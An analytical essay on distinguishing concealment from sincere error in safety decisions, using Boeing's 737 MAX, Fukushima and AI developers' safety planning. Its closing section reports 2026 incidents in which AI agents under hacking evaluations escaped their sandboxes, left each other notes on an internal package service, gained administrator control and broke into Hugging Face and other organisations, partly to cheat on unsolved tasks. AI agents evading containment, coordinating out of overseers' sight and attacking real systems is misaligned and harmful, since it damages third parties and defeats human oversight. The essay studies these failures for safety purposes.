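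If that is right, studies of accidents can barely show whether these conditions are dangerous. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations have them, and ten of the 1,000 have an accident. If the conditions make no difference, about eight of the ten accidents will happen in organisations that have them. If they triple the risk, about nine will. An investigator could hardly tell these two cases apart, and in both, about 99 per cent of the organisations with these conditions would have no accident. Similarly, a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* points out that a safety argument full of holes does not prove that the system is unsafe, and that systems with such arguments often turn out to be safe enough.

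Some of the criticism, however, would hold even if there had been no accident. A reviewer could have noticed before Columbia's last flight that the 99 per cent figure left out known foam losses. GS Yuasa could have checked whether its scanner could show the defects it was meant to find. The Deepwater Horizon crew should not have explained away a failed test. The claim that NASA should have known that foam could destroy a Shuttle relies much more on hindsight.

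Dillon and Tinsley's experiments also avoid the problem, because they did not start from a disaster. Vaughan published her analysis of Challenger in 1996, seven years before the Columbia accident. The Columbia investigators compared the organisational causes of the two accidents and found few differences. This is stronger evidence for her theory than Challenger alone, the accident it was devised to explain. But the comparison was not an independent test, because both accidents happened at NASA and Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation's staff.

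*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should study ordinary work rather than accidents. Rae and Alexander had earlier suggested measuring how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or in operations. This would avoid selecting cases by their outcome, but a low rate would be ambiguous, because even a good test of a safe system leads to no changes. Researchers would also need to check whether the activity detects faults they already know about.

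## When was a danger concealed rather than misjudged?

The people who cleared the Shuttle and the Nimrod to fly mostly seem to have believed their own paperwork. The 737 MAX is a harder case because Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the regulator about a flight-control system involved in two crashes. But someone can hide a fact about a system without knowing that the system is dangerous. An engineer may keep quiet about a change because she thinks it is harmless and expects the paperwork to be expensive.

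The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

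### What Boeing gained from silence

The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and its judgments are severe, but it draws on Boeing's internal emails and on interviews with Boeing and government officials.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 model to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a contract signed in 2011, it would owe Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing could have owed this one customer between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

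Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training for 737 MAX pilots affected the aircraft's design as well as its sales contracts. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, although the FAA was still questioning this and did not give even provisional approval until August 2016. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote of a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

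These facts establish a motive, but a company can have a strong financial reason to want a conclusion and still believe it. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting come closer to showing intent. They record a warning that to "emphasize MCAS is a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a plan to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead. One of the employees who agreed was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee to whom the FAA had delegated some of its checking.

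### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

| Fact | Who at Boeing knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The test pilot's slow response (2012) | At least four authorised representatives, and readers of six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots |
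| The redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed (March 2016) | The programme's general manager and chief project engineer, who approved it | The FAA officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the flight manual |
| A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on over 80 per cent of the fleet (August 2017) | Staff who reported the fault to the supplier and postponed the repair until 2020 | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |

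The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Within hours of approving a redesign that made the system more powerful, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. If it had, the request was deceptive, but if not, one part of the company may have made the request without knowing what another part had just changed.

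The broken warning is harder to explain as a misjudgment. Boeing prepared a notice for its customers and never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft with the fault, about 200 by the time of the first crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the warning as if it worked. Boeing did not consider the warning critical to safety, which may explain why it thought the repair could wait, but not why it gave airlines a manual that was wrong.

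Withholding the simulator result is harder to classify. Boeing told the committee that the rules did not require it to share the documents containing the result, and the committee accepted that no such duty existed. Someone trying to hide the result would probably not have repeated it in six internal documents. But Boeing relied on pilots to correct the system, so it had good reason to run more tests. If only one pilot in 100 would respond too slowly, a single trial would have a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Unless Boeing had run many trials, the result was a strong reason to doubt its assumption.

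### Did Boeing's engineers think MCAS was dangerous?

After a test flight in June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", adding that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. That is close to what happened on the Lion Air flight. An authorised representative also raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it.

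These exchanges suggest a sincere mistake about the danger. The engineers were writing to each other, so they had little reason to feign confidence for the FAA. They had identified the hazard and thought pilots would deal with it. Boeing had also judged that repeated activation would be no worse than a single activation, and it did not redo its analysis of possible failures after making MCAS more powerful.

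Most likely, some Boeing employees concealed how MCAS had changed, while others, and perhaps some of the same people, misjudged what it could do. Confidence that pilots would cope made it easier to justify telling the FAA less, and the FAA could not properly challenge that confidence because it lacked the facts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a "culture of concealment". Its evidence supports the charge of concealment for several facts, but not the stronger claim that Boeing's leaders expected a crash.

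### The regulator's estimate after the first crash

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life, assuming 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019.

The decision is easier to defend when judged by the risk over those few months, which was much smaller than a forecast of 15 crashes suggests. Suppose each of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years. Fifteen crashes would then mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft would fly some 230 such years in seven months, so the chance of a crash before the repair would be about 2.4 per cent. That is very high for an airliner, but an official who heard the figure could sincerely have thought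 that a crash before July was unlikely.

The weak point was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true share was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July rises to about 22 per cent. Two crews had already faced the fault. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the first crew how to switch off the system's power, and the second crew crashed the next day. If each crew had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the two would fail was only 2 per cent. This short record did not support such a low failure rate, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, which was studying the fault because a crew had crashed and had since issued instructions to pilots.

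Those instructions did not mention MCAS, because the FAA had deleted the name from a draft. Its administrator later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that a sensor fault affecting MCAS gave pilots quite different cues from an ordinary runaway, so they would take longer to recognise it. The FAA's explanation may have been sincere, but the deletion left pilots without information they needed. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the instructions were issued, after many of them had asked.

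In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and colleagues told two leading members of the House committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". That seems at odds with the agency's own analysis, which had by then predicted many more crashes, but Bahrami later told investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. If that is true, he did not misstate his own belief, and the failure was that the estimate had not reached him.

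### What the courts settled

In January 2021 the US government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted that the alleged facts were "true and accurate" in a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case while a company meets certain conditions. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reports that the settlement included a $243.6 million penalty and $1.77 billion for airline customers. The penalty alone was within the range of what simulator training could have cost Boeing on its Southwest orders.

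Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' acts, as US law requires of companies, but its admission does not show that its leaders knew about them. According to PubKGroup, the Justice Department concluded that specific individuals committed the misconduct and that it was not pervasive. In 2022 a federal jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud.

The case against the company never reached a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, an official chronology, records the main steps:

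- In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.
- In December 2024 the court rejected a proposed plea agreement.
- In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and in November the court dismissed the charge.

The final deal cost a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case reluctantly, saying the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (FlightGlobal).

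The victims' families appealed, and in March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. So the courts have left Boeing's admission of deception in place without deciding how far up the company the knowledge went or whether anyone understood the danger. The charge concerned misleading a regulator and did not require proof that anyone understood the danger.

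### Fukushima and the request for more study

In 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated internally that a tsunami could be far higher than the plant's defences allowed for. Its managers doubted the estimate and commissioned more study instead of building new defences straight away. Three years later, a tsunami led to meltdowns at the plant.

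This decision could reflect either sincere doubt or deliberate delay. The estimate depended on a disputed view of where a great earthquake could occur, so asking other experts to examine it was not unreasonable in itself. But study also postpones an expensive repair, and a manager who wants to avoid the expense can always ask for more study. The outcome does not show which motive was at work. If the chance of such a wave had been one in 1,000 a year, the chance of one arriving during a three-year study would have been only 0.3 per cent, and managers who delayed for bad reasons would nearly always have escaped notice.

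Japan's parliamentary commission of inquiry blamed collusion between the operator, the regulators and the government. That finding concerns how the institutions behaved and does not establish what each executive believed in 2008. The courts, which had to consider individuals, disagreed. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court held former executives liable to the company in a shareholder lawsuit. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision, finding that they did not have sufficient grounds to foresee the tsunami.

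The main question was whether the 2008 estimate was reliable enough to oblige the executives to act. That is a poor test of whether a company should protect a reactor, because a doubtful estimate of a catastrophe can still justify cheap precautions, though it is a more reasonable test of whether a person should pay damages. A ruling that an executive was not liable therefore doesn't show that the company handled the warning well.

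The two cases differ mainly in what people held back. Boeing's employees knew they had changed MCAS, while the FAA officials who approved the manual did not. TEPCO's executives had only a forecast, which they could doubt in good faith. It is much easier to prove that someone concealed a fact than a belief about the future.

### Three tests and how they can mislead

Martin Wachs, and later Flyvbjerg, interviewed transport planners, some of whom admitted to slanting forecasts. Few people will make such an admission after an accident, so investigators have to rely on documents.

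Investigators can start by comparing private estimates with public ones. If someone assured a regulator that a system was safe but told a colleague the opposite, that is strong evidence of lying. Both statements have to come from the same person, or the public one must at least come from someone who had seen the private estimate. This is why the FAA's "one-off" remark proves little about Bahrami.

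People in large organisations also make many private estimates, and an investigator who looks for a gloomy one will find it. Suppose twenty honest engineers estimate a failure rate, with errors as large as those in the earlier example of ten competing designs. The most pessimistic engineer will typically give a figure nearly nine times the true rate. If the company publishes the middle estimate and an accident then happens, the pessimist's memo will look like a suppressed warning.

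Selective disclosure is easier to detect because investigators can compare what an organisation had with what it passed on. Suppose the chemical company has ten test results for its shutdown system, three of them bad, and reports only the seven good ones. If it had left out three at random, the chance of omitting exactly the three bad ones would be one in 120, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Self-deception is still plausible, because the team may have persuaded itself that each bad test had a faulty set-up. Investigators would need to know whether the team examined the good tests as critically.

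Most of Boeing's omissions favoured less training and less scrutiny. The 2013 minutes are particularly damaging because they record a reason for the wording that has nothing to do with how MCAS worked. But an ordinary approval process also tends to produce one-sided omissions, since companies volunteer what supports their application and answer the questions the regulator asks. An omission is more incriminating if someone knew the regulator was relying on an outdated description.

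A request to change a finding can be the most revealing evidence of concealment, because whoever makes it has already seen the unwelcome result. Engineers revise drafts all the time, so investigators should look at the reason for the request. A broken instrument is evidence about the system, whereas a launch date or a contract is only a reason to want a different answer. Boeing's request to delete MCAS from the manual falls between these, because Boeing had an arguable technical case that pilots did not need the information but also a large financial interest in the FAA agreeing.

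None of the tests works well on people who avoid finding out whether a danger exists. A manager who never orders the second simulator trial has no private estimate to compare, no result to withhold and no finding to alter. The documents do not show whether Boeing's failure to repeat its safety analysis after the redesign was an oversight or a deliberate choice.

### How leaders come to believe a shaded figure

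Deception and sincere error can also occur in the same chain of reports. Suppose an engineer at the chemical company thinks the shutdown system will fail once in 1,000 demands. Her manager passes on a slightly lower figure because she is known to be cautious. His own manager allows for an unfinished repair, and two more managers above him make similar adjustments. If each of the four managers passes on 56 per cent of the risk he was told, the board hears one in 10,000. The board then believes the system is ten times safer than the engineer does, although no manager changed the figure by as much as a factor of two.

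The director who gives that figure to a regulator is sincere and would pass the first test, because his private estimate matches his public one. To find the shading, an investigator has to compare the figure each level received with the one it passed on. Each change may be so small that the person who made it regards it as judgment rather than strategic misrepresentation.

The Boeing record shows more clearly that bad news failed to reach senior staff than that people played it down. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the MCAS redesign in 2016. He told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had trusted the engineers' advice, although none of them reported to him directly. Teal had an interest in saying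 this, and the committee could not directly verify what he had known. But other Boeing staff knew each of these facts, and the company had no reliable way to get that information to him.

People also learn what their leaders want to hear. The MAX programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and avoiding simulator training was an official design objective. In 2016, an internal survey covered the authorised representatives, the Boeing employees the FAA relied on to act for it inside the company. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, though discontented employees may have been more likely to reply.

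Leaders can therefore cause the shading without asking for it or knowing about it. A manager who rewards good news and questions only bad news will receive figures that are too favourable, and may believe them more firmly because so many people seem to agree. A leader's honest confidence in a shaded estimate is very weak evidence that subordinates share it.

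## Do AI developers plan their safety work too optimistically?

To plan its safety work, an AI developer has to forecast when its models will gain a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without help. It also has to forecast when the safeguards against that capability will be ready, which depends partly on how fast its own staff work. Safety depends on the gap between these two dates.

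Suppose a developer plans to finish its safeguards in month 18 and expects the capability in month 24.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | Month 18 | Month 27 |
| Capability arrives | Month 24 | Month 18 |
| Margin | 6 months | −9 months |

The safeguards took 50% longer than planned, a smaller overrun than Buehler's thesis students had, and the capability arrived in three quarters of the expected time. Neither error is unusual, but together they turned a six-month margin into a nine-month deficit. Forecasting too late a date for a capability is an optimistic mistake in safety planning, though it may sound like healthy scepticism about AI, because the developer has less time than it thinks.

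Even when forecasts are unbiased, safeguards can arrive after the capability they are meant for. If the errors in the two forecast dates are independent and each has a standard deviation of six months, safeguards planned for six months before the capability will be late about 24 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require a margin of 14 months. Better tools don't necessarily help. If they make both kinds of work 1.5 times as fast, the safeguards in the example arrive in month 18 and the capability in month 12, so the safeguards are still six months late.

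A shortfall in safeguards is dangerous only if the developer proceeds without them. If it waits nine months for them, it loses time and money because of its bad forecast.

### Forecasts of capabilities

Early AI researchers promised too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

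The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. In late 2025 it asked about a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But there were only 15 problems, as a reader commented under the post, so the result is less surprising than it looks. The model solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 implied about two. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 12 to 62 per cent.

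A second survey, in April and May 2026, covered AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model could then complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reached 3.1 hours.

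The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. As a group, they therefore expected the horizon to more than double in eight months, then take three or four years to grow by a slightly larger factor. These medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily held both views. But such a sharp slowdown needs an explanation, and a developer that planned its safeguards around it would be taking a considerable risk.

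Other forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. The group judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model had scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, had grown slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

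AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to 70–90 per cent in August 2026. The new grade left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which may explain some of the rise. The scenario also showed AI progressing faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030, whereas the scenario had it in March 2027. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't prove that its authors were biased towards early dates.

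A wider group of forecasters also had a mixed record for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the group's predictions were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, while Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the forecasters overshot. So no single correction works for every forecast of AI progress.

Some errors come from choosing the wrong reference class and have nothing to do with hope or fear. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the second a 243-fold one. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an easy task, on which researchers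 had already made most of the simple improvements.

Developers may expect capabilities too early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 coming true at only about 6 per cent. If Anthropic scheduled its safeguards for that date, the error would make it safer. A company would have a problem if it gave investors an early date but let its safety team work to a later one. Safety researchers may have assumed a later date. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a news report from September 2026, says that most safety researchers inside and outside the companies thought they had years to solve the problem of keeping superintelligent systems under human control, though this is a journalist's summary rather than a survey result.

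### How fast do developers think they work?

The best evidence on whether programmers can judge their own speed comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use the tools.

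In one trial, programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 per cent, but it increased that time by 19 per cent. Afterwards, they still thought AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Economists and machine-learning experts outside the trial predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent.

The programmers had some idea of which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they overestimated how much time the AI tools would save. This looks like optimism bias. It isn't quite the planning fallacy, in which people ignore how long similar work took before, because the programmers had no timed record of similar work with AI. Many hours of using the tools did not correct their estimates. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, so she gets little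 feedback on how much time she saved.

The trial was small, and its confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may help much more in new or unfamiliar projects. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the programmers' beliefs about AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect matters more here than whether AI slowed them down.

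The programmers' belief that AI speeds up their work may since have become true. METR (2026) began a second experiment, with 57 developers, in August 2025. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, and the interval again included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer also left unfinished every task that was randomly assigned to be done without it.

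METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for less important work that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

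Records of actual work can also overstate how much AI speeds people up. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) estimated that seven METR staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they gave to an AI agent. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real speedup.

Overestimating the help from AI can delay safeguards. Suppose the developer's safeguards need 27 months of work without AI, half of it coding. If AI triples the speed of coding, the work will take 18 months, as planned. If AI makes coding only 1.5 times as fast, the work will take 22.5 months and use up three quarters of the six-month margin. A developer that relies on its staff's impressions could easily make this mistake. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their coding speed-up at about fourfold, according to AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, who took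 that survey into account, thought the true figure was closer to twofold.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out, within four years, how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions, a problem nobody had solved. The team planned to build an AI system that could do this research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. To test its methods, the team would train some models to misbehave and check whether the methods caught them. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem.

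OpenAI said it was not guaranteed to succeed but was optimistic, because early experiments looked promising and researchers had useful ways to measure progress. This is the inside view, and it is hard to say what the outside view would have been, since no earlier project was much like OpenAI's.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024) that it had never received anything close to the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. A later New Yorker report, relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at around 1 to 2 per cent.

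OpenAI's promise was so vague that it was hard to break. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6 per cent of the total three years later.

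Optimism about research cannot explain why a company withholds computing power from its own team. The four years do not end until July 2027, so the research had not overrun when OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike's explanation was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. This is a reasonable view of research, but it does not explain why the team had so little computing power.

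Changed incentives explain part of the shortage. Five sources told Kahn that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, OpenAI's leaders may have underestimated how much other teams would want the chips, or they may never have meant to provide them. Only evidence of what the leaders intended in July 2023 could show which explanation is right.

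### Will the safeguards be ready?

Before most of these events, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that developers would probably not have strong safeguards in time. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he thought it unlikely that a developer could make an auditable case that an AI system posed very little risk of catastrophe if the system outperformed top human experts and arrived within about four years.

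One obstacle is securing models against the most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this within four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity. The other obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. He expects known methods to provide too little evidence to rule it out. He also thinks companies are unlikely to pause without outside pressure.

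The four years have not passed, but one early sign supports this forecast. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading developer is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, a much lower standard than the one Greenblatt has in mind. In August 2026 AI Futures Project doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached even this level, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. Most of the group's measures of AI progress were at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. As in the margin example, the safeguard was further behind than the capability. But this is one safeguard, judged by the group that wrote the scenario, which adds that security might look better if it counted only the protection of the models themselves.

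### Promises to test and to pause

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be true. It could check by putting known faults into a model and seeing whether the new procedure catches as many as the old one. Without such a comparison, we can conclude from the shorter schedule only that OpenAI was in a hurry, not that it misjudged the risk.

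A developer can also weaken its promise to pause. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and described the aim as to avoid slowing development.

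Under the old pledge, the developer in the margin example would have had to wait nine months to make up its nine-month deficit. Under the new rule, it would have to wait only if it was well ahead, which may be rare. AI Futures Project's scenario predicted a lead of three to nine months among the top American companies, but when the group graded the scenario, it put the lead at no more than two months.

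There is a serious argument for the change. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability arrives at about the same time, and the company that cared most about safeguards has less influence over how the others use it. Competition has become closer since 2023, but Anthropic already had competitors then and could have foreseen that a pause would be expensive. Anthropic was therefore probably too optimistic about what it would be willing to give up, even if everyone who wrote the original pledge was sincere. Removing the pledge did not rule out pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some training in 2026 after their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

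### A target that OpenAI met

OpenAI does sometimes meet an ambitious deadline. In 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had done so. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured the result itself, and a company can more easily meet a target it has defined. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

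OpenAI said it had met its target for an AI system to speed up its own AI research. Its 2023 plan also involved building an AI system that could do research, in that case on safety, but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible after ten months. The targets differed in difficulty, and two cases cannot establish a pattern. Still, they suggest that the 2023 plan failed more because of OpenAI's priorities than because its staff are bad at forecasting.

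The cause of a developer's delays matters more to anyone relying on its dates than the average size of its overruns. If the developer in the margin example is merely optimistic, its safety team can plan for 27 months instead of 18 and start earlier. But if managers give the team's chips to a product launch, adjusting the schedule won't get the safeguards finished on time.

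## What do the incidents of 2026 show about AI developers' confidence in their safeguards?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies were measuring how well the models could hack, so they had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from hacking with them. They relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept the models off the internet. The models were working as agents, which run programs and take many steps without a person directing them.

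| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assumed | The sandbox kept agents off the internet and apart from each other | The sandbox, built by an outside firm, had no internet access |
| What happened | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents |
| What it missed | Warnings in late May, late June and early July | Records of the attacks, the oldest from January |
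| What led to the discovery | A security alert and Hugging Face's own disclosure | OpenAI's disclosure |
| What it changed | Several independent barriers, wider monitoring and a rule for pausing | Live monitoring, stronger sandboxes and checks on outside firms |

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI let its agents use an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on this service in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident in July still did not know about the notes or see why they mattered.

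On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company had not yet understood the wider implications. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it found without asking why agents kept looking for them, much as NASA added putty to the Shuttle's booster joints and kept flying.

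The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after another alert. It told the public a day later.

There was also a warning in OpenAI's test scores. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. However, the link between unsolved tasks and rule-breaking is much easier to see in hindsight.

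Three outside researchers confirmed the scale of the attack after six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, using a model that had taken part in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. That account may be incomplete, but what it does say is probably accurate, because OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

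OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning during training and testing as well as in everyday use. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this attack, so catching the same attack is an easy test.

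### How Anthropic's first explanation changed

Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests involved in the incidents. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open.

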